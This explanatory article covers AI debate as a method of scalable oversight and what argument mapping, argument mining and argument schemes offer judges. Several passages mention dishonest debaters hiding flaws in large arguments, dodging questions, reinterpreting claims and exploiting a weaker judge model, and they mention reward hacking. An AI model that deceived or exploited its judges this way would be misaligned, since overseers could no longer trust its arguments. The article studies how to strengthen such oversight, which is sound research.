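# Computational argumentation and argument mapping as precedents for AI debate trees

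## AI debates and the recording of arguments as graphs

In AI debate, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge with less knowledge or ability, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Researchers study it mainly as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot fully check. The usual record of a debate is a free-text transcript, which gives the speeches in order but does not mark which claims answer which. An argument graph records the same material as nodes, one for each claim or argument, with links showing which nodes attack or support which others. Lawyers, logicians, computer scientists and the builders of discussion websites were drawing such graphs well before anyone proposed AI debate, and their experience is relevant to whether a judge would do better with a graph than with a transcript.

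AI researchers also use "debate" for a method in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from debate before a judge, because the voting method is meant to produce better answers and has no judge to convince.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves. Because the debates serve as a training signal, a user can later ask the trained system a question and take its opening answer without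 holding a debate.

The debate approach depends on a claim that the three researchers regard as empirical, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

*AI safety via debate* (2018) uses the example of deciding where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater can't think of another statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice had answered Bob by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate follows one line of dispute to its end, and no one lists all the considerations, such as Bali's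 beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, which has the same title, describes this as focusing on simpler and simpler factual disputes until one is simple enough to judge directly.

Irving and his co-authors compare debate to the board game Go to explain why a single line of argument can settle a question. The best opening move in Go depends on a tree of possible continuations too large for a novice to inspect. But a novice can count the score at the end of one game between strong players, and that score is evidence about the opening.

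The mathematical version replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the length of the question q. With no debaters, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one debater may supply a supporting statement x, the question becomes whether ∃x H(q, x) is true, and the judge can now handle the larger class NP. An opponent who may reply with y turns this into ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): is there a statement that survives every reply? With a number of turns that grows polynomially, the formula is

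∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

and optimal play answers any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

A debate over the number of primes up to 2ⁿ shows how the mechanism works. Alice states the total and how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range, which also gives the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about n rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues present these results only as analogies. The results assume optimal play, and a human judge is not a fixed algorithm.

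The paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of a picture, while two search programs saw all of it. When the pixels were random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Without the commitment, it won 74.4% of the time, because the lying program could change its claimed digit during the game. Neither program could lie about the pixels, which makes the test much easier than an argument in words.

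Theorists have since worked on the case where a dishonest debater builds an argument so large that the honest one knows it contains a flaw but cannot find it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a later protocol, prover-estimator debate, as progress on this problem, though its guarantees hold only on average. Researchers have also used debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this training makes models less prone to earn reward by exploiting flaws in how another AI model grades them. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that debaters trained against a weaker judge model can learn to exploit the judge.

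### One dispute, written two ways

A short debate about a software patch illustrates the difference between a transcript and a graph. One debater, the defender, claims that the patch is safe to deploy. The other, the critic, objects that it alters the login check, and the defender replies that this edit only renames a variable. The critic then points out that the payment module is untested. The defender replies that the patch does not touch that module. The critic answers that the module imports a file that the patch changes, and the debate ends.

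That paragraph is close to a free-text transcript. The same six statements, with a letter for each, make this tree:

```
R: "the software patch is safe to deploy"
├── A attacks R: "it alters the login check"
│   └── B attacks A: "the edit only renames a variable"
└── C attacks R: "the payment module is untested"
    └── D attacks C: "the patch does not touch payments"
        └── E attacks D: "payments imports a file that the patch changes"
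```

The tree shows explicitly that C goes back to R and is unrelated to B, which a reader of the paragraph has to work out. It also loses a little information, since it doesn't record the order of the speeches or who made them.

### The game tree and the argument tree

The diagram above is an argument tree. Every node except the root R has exactly one parent, the claim it answers, and a debater actually made every claim in it. (If E also attacked B, it would have two parents, and the drawing would be an argument graph but no longer a tree.)

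A game tree contains every debate that could be played. The branches at each node are the statements the next speaker could choose, and a path from top to bottom is one complete debate. The patch dispute, from R to E in order of speaking, is a single path through its game tree. Nearly all the other statements in that tree were never made. For example, the critic could have opened by asking for a way to reverse the patch, or the defender could have answered A with a test of the login check.

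Branches of a game tree are alternative moves, and the speaker takes only one, whereas A and C both appear in the argument tree because the critic raised both, and the defender has to deal with both. In a game tree, the judge's decision comes at the end of each path, and the value of the opening statement follows from what the best players would choose along the way. An argument tree has no players, so a verdict on R has to come from a reader or from a rule about attacks and their targets.

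Writers on AI debate often conflate game trees with argument trees. *AI safety via debate* (2018) refers in one place to "the exponentially large tree of all possible debates", which is a game tree, and in another to all the points and counterpoints relevant to the issue, which sounds like an argument tree. The figure in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) is a game tree, since it shows the arguments each debater could make at each turn. In slides on their later theoretical work, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras describe debaters who understand "the full tree of relevant information" and a human who verifies one path down it.

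The game tree is easy to confuse with the tree of arguments, because when every statement must answer the one just before it, a path through the game tree is also a chain of attacks. The two trees differ once a debater may return to an earlier claim. Under a strict reading of the 2018 rule against switching, the critic would have lost the debate by moving from A to C. A strong critic would have chosen one objection at the start, and the record would then have been either R, A, B or R, C, D, E. The hope that one path is evidence about the rest applies to the game tree, and it depends on strong play. A graph of the arguments that two debaters happened to make gives no assurance about the arguments they left out.

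### Nodes, links and kinds of attack

Nodes represent different things in different traditions. *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence* (Reed, Walton and Macagno, 2007) surveys diagrams in which a node is usually a proposition and an arrow is an inference from premise to conclusion. In formal argumentation theory, a node is often a whole argument, including its premises and conclusion, and an arrow is an attack. The patch tree follows the second convention, though each of its arguments is only a sentence long. All of its links are attacks. A support link would run from one claim to another that it favours, for instance from "a second engineer reviewed the edit" to B.

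Attacks can target different parts of an argument. The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces from Roderick Chisholm to John Pollock, starts from the inference that an object is red because it looks red. A rebuttal gives a reason against the conclusion, such as a reliable witness's statement that the object is white. An undercutting attack targets the step from premise to conclusion. If red lights are shining on the object, its looking red tells us little. The lights are no reason to think that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red in red light. Reed and colleagues explain that, on Pollock's account, a rebuttal weaker than the argument it targets can only diminish that argument.

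Later systems also allow an attack on a premise, which argumentation theorists call undermining. For example, someone can undermine the argument about the red object by denying that it looks red. A student exercise in *Argumentation theory* (Vesic and Doder, 2024) shows the difference between the other two kinds of attack, rebutting and undercutting. It starts with the rule that birds fly and the conclusion that a certain bird flies. The argument that this bird is a penguin, and that penguins do not fly, rebuts the conclusion. A further rule, that the first rule does not apply to penguins, undercuts the inference but doesn't settle whether the bird flies.

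In the patch example, R is stated without reasons, so A and C can attack only its conclusion, which makes both rebuttals. B is most naturally an undercut, since on B's account the patch alters the login check without endangering anything. A reader who doesn't count renaming a variable as altering the check would say that B attacks A's premise. D can also be classified in two ways, depending on how much of the argument the person drawing the graph writes out. D is compatible with the payment module being untested and challenges only whether that matters, so it undercuts C. If the graph includes C's unstated premise, that the patch can affect payments, D undermines that premise.

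### Premises that work jointly and separately

Logicians call premises linked when they support a conclusion only together, and convergent when each supports it separately. James Freeman gives an example of each. "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" are linked premises for the conclusion that Socrates is mortal, because without the first, the second has no bearing on his mortality. Two reasons for calling Socrates a great man are convergent, since either would count without the other: he spent his life thinking about what matters and why, and he met his death bravely. Freeman draws linked premises as one unit with a single arrow and gives each convergent premise its own arrow. According to *The linked convergent distinction* (2014), the idea of convergence goes back to Monroe Beardsley, and Stephen Thomas coined the word "linked" for its opposite.

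Refuting one of two linked premises defeats the argument, whereas separate reasons must be refuted one by one. ICAR's dictionary entry *Convergent argumentation* gives the example of someone who will buy a computer because the old one is ageing, a favourite brand is on discount and a bonus has just come in. Refuting that case, ICAR adds, means refuting each of the reasons.

The distinction between linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, and separate premises, which each support it independently, matters for AI debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei want a debater to lose if one of their arguments is flawed, even if they gave several, because otherwise a short exchange could not stand in for a large tree of arguments. This rule is sound for linked premises, but when several weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case, a debater can lose even though their conclusion is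 still well supported. Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledge this problem and suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. An argument graph could show explicitly whether premises are linked or separate, which a transcript does not do. Someone must still classify the premises correctly, and *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure* (Yu, 2025) finds that the boundary between the two kinds can be ambiguous.

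### Where the diagrams came from

The English logician Richard Whately printed a tree of premises under an "Ultimate Conclusion" in his *Elements of Logic* in the early nineteenth century, but few followed him. In the early twentieth century the American jurist John Henry Wigmore charted the evidence in criminal trials. In one chart, the hypothesis to prove is that a man who died within three hours of drinking whiskey was poisoned. Colic is a rival explanation, and his leg cramps and clenched teeth are evidence against it. Lawyers largely forgot the charts until scholars of evidence revived them late in the century. Beardsley's 1950 textbook brought numbered statements and arrows into logic teaching. In 1958 Stephen Toulmin added the warrant, which justifies the step from data to conclusion and was only implicit in Beardsley's arrows. For example, a man's birth in Bermuda suggests that he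 is British, and the warrant is a law that makes people born there British. Toulmin's model also allows for a qualifier ("presumably") and for exceptions. Around 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel devised issue-based information systems for planners, with questions, candidate answers, and arguments for and against each answer.

Phan Minh Dung's 1995 paper, by contrast, left out the content of arguments. It represented only a set of arguments and which of them attack which, and used this to define which arguments a reasoner may accept. A retrospective written 25 years later under the same title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, lists support links among the many things others added to the model. Mapping software developed alongside the theory. Araucaria, from the University of Dundee, let an analyst highlight passages of a text and join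 them into a diagram, and Tim van Gelder's Rationale was used mainly to teach critical thinking. Websites such as Debategraph (2008) and later Kialo let the public build maps by adding claims for and against a thesis.

AI debate researchers adopted a similar structure after running into problems with free-text debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics problems before a non-expert judge. In free text, the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer away from weak spots, and the judge found it hard to track which objections had been answered. The team therefore had each side state its case as two to four short claims. The opponent objected to particular claims, and the next round addressed only one contested objection. This produces an argument tree that the debaters extend down one branch.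 A dishonest debater could still reinterpret a vague claim when it was attacked, so the team added cross-examination.

Debate research has since used both free text and graphs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) returned to free text, with quoted evidence and a judge who could take part. *ARGORA* (2026) prompted language models to write each argument directly into a debate graph, labelled "agree" or "disagree". *GRASP* (2026) had five models generate arguments on 50 public motions to study the pattern of attack and defence separately from the style of the speeches.

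## Turning prose into a graph and why people do it differently

Drawing the tree for the patch dispute took little judgement because each of the six statements made a single point. Mapping ordinary prose takes more. Researchers in argument mining, the field that extracts argument graphs from text, usually divide the work into four tasks. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cutting the text into segments, classifying each segment (as a claim or a premise, for example), finding which segments are related, and labelling each relation as support or attack. Some analysts also add premises that the author left unstated. Mistakes in early tasks affect later ones, since an analyst who misses a segment can't link it to others.

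*An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts* (Peldszus and Stede, 2016) uses a text about energy-saving light bulbs that is short enough to follow through all the steps. Paraphrased, it reads: These bulbs contain toxins. A single bulb can hold up to five milligrams of mercury. Shops should therefore stop selling them, unless they are unbreakable. Unfortunately, they are not.

### How researchers measure agreement

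To find out whether people can do this reliably, researchers give the same texts to several annotators and compare the results. The percentage of agreement can mislead when one label is rare. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016), three annotators looked at 4,922 pairs of units and decided whether one unit attacked the other. They agreed 99.6% of the time, but they marked fewer than 1% of the pairs as attacks, so people who never marked an attack would also have agreed almost perfectly.

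Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Cohen's formula compares two annotators, and a version by Joseph Fleiss handles larger groups. For *Ranking the annotators* (Peldszus and Stede, 2013), 26 students marked each segment of some short texts as the central claim, a support or an attack. They agreed 72% of the time, against 33% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.58.

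Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can give some disagreements more weight than others, and one variant also compares where annotators placed the boundaries of each unit. Klaus Krippendorff suggests treating values of at least 0.8 as reliable and values from 0.67 to 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions. For the attack links in the essays, kappa was 0.74.

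### Cutting the text and finding the claims

An annotator has to decide how small a unit should be. If each sentence of the light-bulb text is one unit, the condition "unless they are unbreakable" becomes part of the claim that shops should stop selling the bulbs, and the graph has no separate objection for the last sentence to rebut. Splitting the text at clauses gives five units and keeps the objection separate. Stab and Gurevych's annotators had the same problem with sentences that concede a point before making a claim. In one, the writer concedes that technology sometimes complicates life but argues that its convenience matters more. The annotators often left such sentences whole, which left an attacking premise out of the graph. Finer splits also produce more nodes, which can change the result under some numerical scoring methods.

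The annotator must also leave out material that is not part of any argument. Such material made up about a third of the words in Stab and Gurevych's 402 essays, which students had posted on an online forum for feedback.

Annotators agreed most about the main claim of an essay (kappa 0.88), slightly less about premises (0.83), and least about intermediate claims (0.64). When one annotator found an intermediate claim in a sentence, another labelled the sentence a premise about 31% of the time. Intermediate claims are hard to label partly because they have two roles. In the light-bulb text, "these bulbs contain toxins" is both a conclusion drawn from the mercury figure and a reason to stop selling the bulbs. Beardsley's convention gives such a statement both labels, while other conventions reserve "claim" for the statement at the root. Annotators don't have to choose a label if the graph records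 only links, since the arrows into and out of a node show its role.

### Supplying what the author left out

Nothing in the light-bulb text connects toxins to a ban. Logicians call an argument with a missing premise an enthymeme, and there is usually more than one way to complete it. "No shop should sell a product that contains toxins" would make the argument valid, but few people would accept it, and it would make breakage irrelevant. "No shop should sell a product that is likely to release toxins in the home" is more plausible and explains why an unbreakable bulb would be an exception. Whether the objection has any force therefore depends on the choice of premise.

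Sometimes the missing statement is the conclusion. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, one party says that a carbon tax reduces emissions, and its opponents say that the tax raises costs for households and firms. The graph shows the second statement attacking the first, but both could easily be true. The cost objection really counts against an unstated proposal that the government should introduce the tax. If an analyst adds that proposal as the root, the claim about emissions supports it, the claim about costs attacks it, and nothing attacks the claim about emissions.

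There is little evidence on how consistently people supply missing premises. Stab and Gurevych list one earlier collection, built with the Araucaria software, in which analysts added implicit components, but they list its reliability as unknown. The annotators of the essays and the light-bulb text worked only with the text as written.

### Linking the units and labelling the links

When one essay annotator marked a premise as supporting a claim, another left the same pair unlinked 39% of the time but called it an attack less than 1% of the time. Annotators therefore disagreed mostly about where a premise belonged and rarely about whether it supported or attacked a claim. They agreed less about where a premise belonged when a paragraph contained several claims or a chain of reasoning.

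The rules for drawing the graph also affect the result. Stab and Gurevych required a tree, so each premise could support or attack only one other statement. They argue that this suits essays, whose writers tend to start with a claim and then collect reasons for it. A tree suits debates less well, because a debater can use one fact to answer two objections.

Distinguishing kinds of attack makes annotation harder. "Unless they are unbreakable" could rebut the conclusion by naming bulbs that shops may sell, or it could undercut the step from toxins to a ban, since toxins sealed inside a bulb do no harm. When one of the 26 students marked an objection as an undercut, another called it a rebuttal 47% of the time and an undercut only 15% of the time. Peldszus and Stede thought perfect agreement unlikely, because the distinction often depends on interpretation.

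The students' kappa for the complete graph, with every role, label and target, was 0.38. They had spent only about half an hour with the guidelines, and some were not very committed to the task. The six who were best at finding the central claim reached 0.69. Three trained annotators later reached 0.83, which is high, but the texts used in this work are unusually clean. Most are about five segments long, and every segment matters to the argument, because Peldszus and Stede corrected the language and removed digressions from the texts they collected.

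Annotators agree less on less tidy writing. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) covers essays by schoolchildren, and *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020) covers students' reviews of each other's business ideas. The table shows annotator agreement for both corpora and for the forum essays. The values are Krippendorff's alpha, except those for links in the forum essays, which are kappa.

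| Texts | Units | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Forum essays (Stab and Gurevych) | 0.77 | 0.71 for support, 0.74 for attack |
| School essays (*A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure*) | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Peer reviews (*A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German*) | 0.57 | 0.49 |

### Annotating real debates

Speakers in a live debate interrupt each other, leave sentences unfinished and avoid questions. *QT30* (Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation of 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which an audience questions a panel of politicians and other public figures. The team trained more than 60 students for 15 hours and kept the best 38. The annotators rewrote each utterance as a sentence that makes sense on its own and linked the sentences, and a colleague reviewed every graph. Their agreement was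 0.56 on a measure that combines segmentation, argument structure and the speaker's intention.

The annotators followed Inference Anchoring Theory, a method that ties each proposition to the utterance that expressed it, so the graph records who said what. The Centre for Argument Technology's *A Quick Start Guide to Inference Anchoring Theory (IAT)* (2023) distinguishes information nodes, which contain propositions, from scheme nodes, which connect them. A similar division is central to the Argument Interchange Format, a shared way of storing argument graphs that grew out of a 2005 meeting in Budapest. The format has separate nodes for steps of inference, conflicts and preferences. Because an inference is itself a node, an undercut can point directly at it. The format lets different programs read the same graph, but it doesn't affect whether two analysts would draw the same one.

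*Disagreement space in argument analysis* (Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed, 2022) examines the disagreements themselves. A second annotator drew graphs for 67 excerpts from the programme, and a senior analyst compared each pair of graphs and sorted 1,402 differences. About 65% were errors under the project's guidelines, such as an arrow pointing the wrong way or an "I think" that should have been removed. Another 20% came from vague language. In the remaining 15%, the passage had two distinct readings and both graphs were correct. For example, the politician Andy Burnham said that Covid cases were at their highest since January but were not leading to hospital admissions, then ended with "So creeping up." One annotator wrote that cases were creeping up, and the other wrote that deaths were.

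These percentages depend on one person's judgement, and different guidelines would count different things as errors. Even so, ambiguity about the structure of an argument turned up in 85% of the graphs. Better training would reduce the errors but not remove that ambiguity.

### One paragraph, two verdicts

A small ambiguity can reverse the outcome of a debate. Suppose someone writes this about the software patch: "The patch is safe to deploy. It does alter the login check, but a second engineer has reviewed the edit. She wrote the original check."

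The last sentence could be a reason to trust the review, on the unstated premise that the person who wrote a piece of code is the best at spotting mistakes in it. It could equally be a reason to distrust the review, on the premise that a reviewer should be independent of the code. Software teams have good grounds for both premises. The two graphs differ in one link:

```
Graph 1
1: "the patch is safe to deploy"
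└── 2 attacks 1: "it alters the login check"
    └── 3 attacks 2: "a second engineer has reviewed the edit"
        └── 4 supports 3: "she wrote the original check"
```

Graph 2
1: "the patch is safe to deploy"
└── 2 attacks 1: "it alters the login check"
    └── 3 attacks 2: "a second engineer has reviewed the edit"
        └── 4 attacks 3: "she wrote the original check"
```

Under a simple rule, an argument stands unless another argument that stands attacks it. In Graph 1 nothing attacks 3, so 3 defeats 2, and the claim that the patch is safe stands. In Graph 2 nothing attacks 4, so 4 defeats 3. With 3 defeated, 2 stands, and the claim that the patch is safe falls. The rule is the same in both graphs, so the opposite verdicts come entirely from how the analyst read five words.

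Analysts often settle such cases with the principle of charity, which favours the reading that makes an argument stronger. If one author wrote the whole paragraph to defend the patch, analysts applying this principle would choose Graph 1, because in Graph 2 the author undermines their own case. If the last sentence came from a critic, Graph 2 is the natural reading. The choice therefore depends on who was speaking, which a bare argument tree doesn't record.

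Philosophers disagree about how charitably an analyst should interpret an argument. *A New Approach to Charity* reports that textbooks usually recommend a strong version of charity, in which the analyst makes the argument as rational as possible. The paper defends a more moderate version. *Interpreting Arguments* (2002) objects that there are many theories of rationality, and argues that the analyst should reconstruct what the author meant to communicate.

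The choice of graph also depends on the analyst's purpose. In *A Dialogic Exercise*, the character Charmides analyses arguments to find out whether their conclusions are true, so he feels free to add better premises and evidence. Someone assessing how well a particular speaker argued could not make such additions. In *Analysing practical argumentation*, Brun and Betz list several aims of argument analysis, including finding an argument's implicit assumptions and working out which positions a person can reasonably hold given the state of a debate. An analyst with either aim could reasonably draw both graphs of the login dispute and report that the verdict depends on whether the reviewer needs to be independent.

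### What language models achieve

Language models can now perform all of these steps. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini in stages. The model first lists the relevant statements and picks the main conclusion. It then finds the statements that support or attack that conclusion, and repeats the search for each of those statements. In response to further prompts, it adds unstated premises and identifies undercuts. One test passage contains the argument that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college can't afford to lose their fees. The system added the missing premise that the teacher has to follow the college board's priorities.

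The system's results differed greatly across three evaluations. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, it identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and matched about 81% of the links in the textbook's diagrams, counting only arguments in which at least two units matched. Two people also rated its graphs from 1 to 3, giving an average of 2.96 for completeness and 2.92 for faithfulness, which is whether the text supported everything in the graph.

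The third test used Stab and Gurevych's essays and required each unit to match the human annotation exactly. The system scored 33 out of 100 for finding units and 0.4 for links, while a specially trained system from 2022 had scored 85 and 56. When the researchers supplied the correct units, the score for links rose to 23 on the essays and to 52 on abstracts of medical trials. The older system had scored 40 for links on the abstracts, but it had found its own units.

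The essays are much longer than the textbook passages, which explains some of the gap, and the scoring explains much of the rest. Exact matching penalises a sensible graph that divides a sentence in an unexpected place, whereas the raters accepted alternative interpretations. A high faithfulness rating therefore does not show that a graph is the only faithful one. A rater could reasonably give full marks to both graphs of the login dispute. Pirozelli and colleagues also noticed that the system's graphs varied considerably from run to run, and they suggest generating several and keeping the most coherent. That may produce a better graph, but people who rely on it will not see the alternatives.

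Labelling a given pair of statements is easier. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) compared models up to GPT-5.2 on two datasets with human labels and found OpenAI's models ahead of Llama and DeepSeek. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used 481 pairs of statements from European Parliament debates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly between support, attack and no relation 74% of the time. The human experts agreed with each other on 76.6% of the pairs, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.54, so a model is unlikely to score much higher against their labels.

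Cunningham and colleagues also found that summarising a debate before drawing its graph can distort it. One disputed provision asked the EU to continue a programme of regulatory reform. On a scale from 0 to 1, its computed strength was 0.47 in the graph of the full debate, which indicates slight net opposition. When the smaller Claude Haiku model summarised the debate first, the strength rose to 0.89, because the summary kept only one of the objections. With a summary by Claude Sonnet, it was 0.54. Some of the change may come from mislabelled links, since Haiku also built the graphs and labelled only 68% of the test pairs correctly.

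### Who should draw the graph in a debate

The annotators of essays and television programmes had no stake in the result. In AI debate, the two sides argue for opposite verdicts, so each has an incentive to favour one graph over another.

A debater who draws the whole graph can present an evasive reply as an attack on the objection it avoids. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues found that even neutral annotators often marked a politician's response as an answer when it did not answer the question. If the opponent draws the graph, they can fill in an unstated premise with one that is easy to refute. *Charity for Moral Reasons?* (Stevens, 2021) argues that people have a moral duty to interpret each other's arguments charitably, and that how much charity they owe depends on the type of dialogue. A zero-sum debate gives debaters little incentive to meet this duty.

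A separate model could draw the graph without favouring either side. But in a case like the login dispute, its choice of label would decide the winner, and the judge might never learn that another label was possible.

It would be better for debaters to write their own claims, state the premises they rely on, and name the claim that each new argument attacks or supports. The opponent could then challenge any of those links. OpenAI's 2019 experiments worked partly this way, with debaters making short claims that their opponents could object to one at a time. When the debaters can't agree on a link, the system can compute the verdict under both versions. The disagreement matters only if the verdicts differ, as they do in the login dispute. The judge should then see both graphs and decide whether having written the original check makes the engineer's review more or less trustworthy.

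## Argument schemes and critical questions as templates for rebuttal

Once a debater has named the claim they are attacking, argumentation theorists' lists of argument schemes can help them find something wrong with it. An argument scheme is a common pattern of defeasible reasoning, which supports its conclusion but can fail when new information arrives. Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are standard tests for an argument of that kind. The idea descends from Aristotle's "topics", and the best-known modern catalogue, by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, has about sixty schemes. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the decisions of AI agents, describes the catalogue as "pre-packaged cross-examination".

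One simple scheme is argument from example, which generalises from a single case. Cerutti, Toniolo and Norman (2017), in *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation*, find it in a BBC radio debate about debt. The campaigner Nick Dearden said that a smoothly running economy has to reward certain behaviour, and cited South Korea's policies to encourage saving as an example. One critical question for this scheme is whether the claim about the example is true.

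### Argument from expert opinion

Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, give the scheme for appeals to experts as follows:

- Major premise: E is an expert in the subject that claim A belongs to.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

Walton attached six critical questions to it. Godden and Walton explain what each one tests, so the questions can be sorted by the kind of attack they produce.

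| Question | What it asks | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert? | The inference |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field A belongs to? | The major premise |
| Opinion | What did E say that implies A? | The minor premise |
| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable? | The inference |
| Consistency | Does A fit what other experts say? | The inference and the conclusion |
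| Backup evidence | Does E's statement rest on evidence? | The inference |

Most of the questions attack the inference, because an appeal to an expert can go wrong even when both premises are true. A biased expert is still an expert and still made the statement, but the statement is weaker evidence for A. The consistency question works in two ways, because other experts' disagreement casts doubt on this expert's reliability and is also a direct reason to think that A is false. Which part of the argument a question attacks depends partly on the scheme's wording. If the major premise doesn't mention a field, the field question attacks the inference instead.

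### Who has to supply the evidence

Suppose an argument relies on an expert, and a critic asks only whether the expert is reliable. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes two theories of what happens next. Under the shifting burden theory, the argument fails until its proponent gives a good answer. Under the backup evidence theory, the question has no effect until the critic gives some reason for asking it.

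Either theory would cause trouble in AI debate if it applied to every critical question. Under the shifting burden theory, a dishonest critic could ask all six questions in one short turn, and the honest debater would have to spend the rest of the debate answering them. Under the backup evidence theory, a dishonest debater could cite an expert who never looked into the matter, and a critic without access to the expert's work would have no way to object.

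Carneades, a computer model named after a Greek sceptic, applies different rules to different questions. It represents critical questions as additional premises and distinguishes three types of premise:

- An ordinary premise needs support from the start.
- An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the proponent must support it.
- An exception defeats the argument only if the opponent produces evidence for it.

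In the expert opinion scheme, the two original premises are ordinary premises. Gordon and colleagues treat the expertise and backup evidence questions as assumptions, because experts are usually credible and usually have grounds for what they say. A critic can challenge either assumption just by asking. They treat the trustworthiness and consistency questions as exceptions, because it is easier to find one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove that there were none. In general, the side with better access to the evidence should produce it. Gordon and colleagues regard the classification as a policy choice that can vary between domains.

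The logician Bart Verheij argued that questions about a scheme's stated premises are redundant because they only ask whether the premises are true. Gordon and colleagues reply that in a dialogue it also matters whether silence counts as agreement. Under Dutch civil law, for example, a plaintiff who claims to have a contract must give evidence of an offer and an acceptance even if the defendant says nothing, so the offer and acceptance are ordinary premises, not assumptions.

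Carneades also lets the required amount of evidence change during a dispute. In a murder trial, a defendant who claims self-defence has to produce some evidence of it, and one witness may be enough. The prosecution then has to persuade the jury that the killing was not in self-defence. A debate protocol could work the same way, with a critic needing only modest evidence to raise an exception and the debater who made the argument then having to show that the exception doesn't apply.

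A critical question may achieve little even when the critic doesn't have to back it with evidence. The philosopher Robert Pinto pointed out that a proponent can often answer in a few words. For example, a proponent who is asked whether there is another way to reach a goal can reply that they can't think of one. Godden and Walton accept that this answer restores the argument and that the critic then has to name an alternative. They conclude that a critical question can be a probe, which needs no evidence, or an objection, which does.

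### Typed rebuttals in a debate

Carneades evaluates arguments but has no rules for taking turns, which a debate protocol could supply. A debater would declare a scheme and fill in its premises. The opponent would choose one critical question, and the protocol would look up whether that question needs evidence. The judge would then see a rebuttal labelled with the question and the kind of attack. The Argument Interchange Format can already store most of this, since its inference nodes record which scheme an argument uses.

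In the patch dispute, the critic objects that the patch alters the login check, and in one version the defender replies that a second engineer has reviewed the edit. The defender could declare this as an argument from expert opinion: the engineer is an expert on login code, she found the edit safe, and so it is safe. The critic doubts that she is independent and chooses the trustworthiness question. Because that question is an exception, the critic has to give evidence, and the judge sees this:

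```
Defender's argument: expert opinion ("a second engineer found the edit safe")
Critic's question:   trustworthiness (exception: the critic must give evidence)
Critic's evidence:   "she wrote the original check"
Kind of attack:      undercut
```

The remark about the original check was ambiguous in free text, and the label removes that ambiguity. The defender could also cite the same fact to answer the expertise question, and the label would show that too. The judge still has to decide how much the fact counts against the engineer's review. If the critic had chosen the backup evidence question instead, merely asking whether the engineer had tested the edit would have forced the defender to show her test results or lose the argument.

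*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) describes a similar procedure without an opposing debater. Nine language models gave verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the best-fitting scheme for each argument from a list of thirteen and reworded that scheme's critical questions to suit the dilemma. The model that had given the verdict answered the questions, and two judge models scored the answers on whether the claims were believable, relevant and sufficient.

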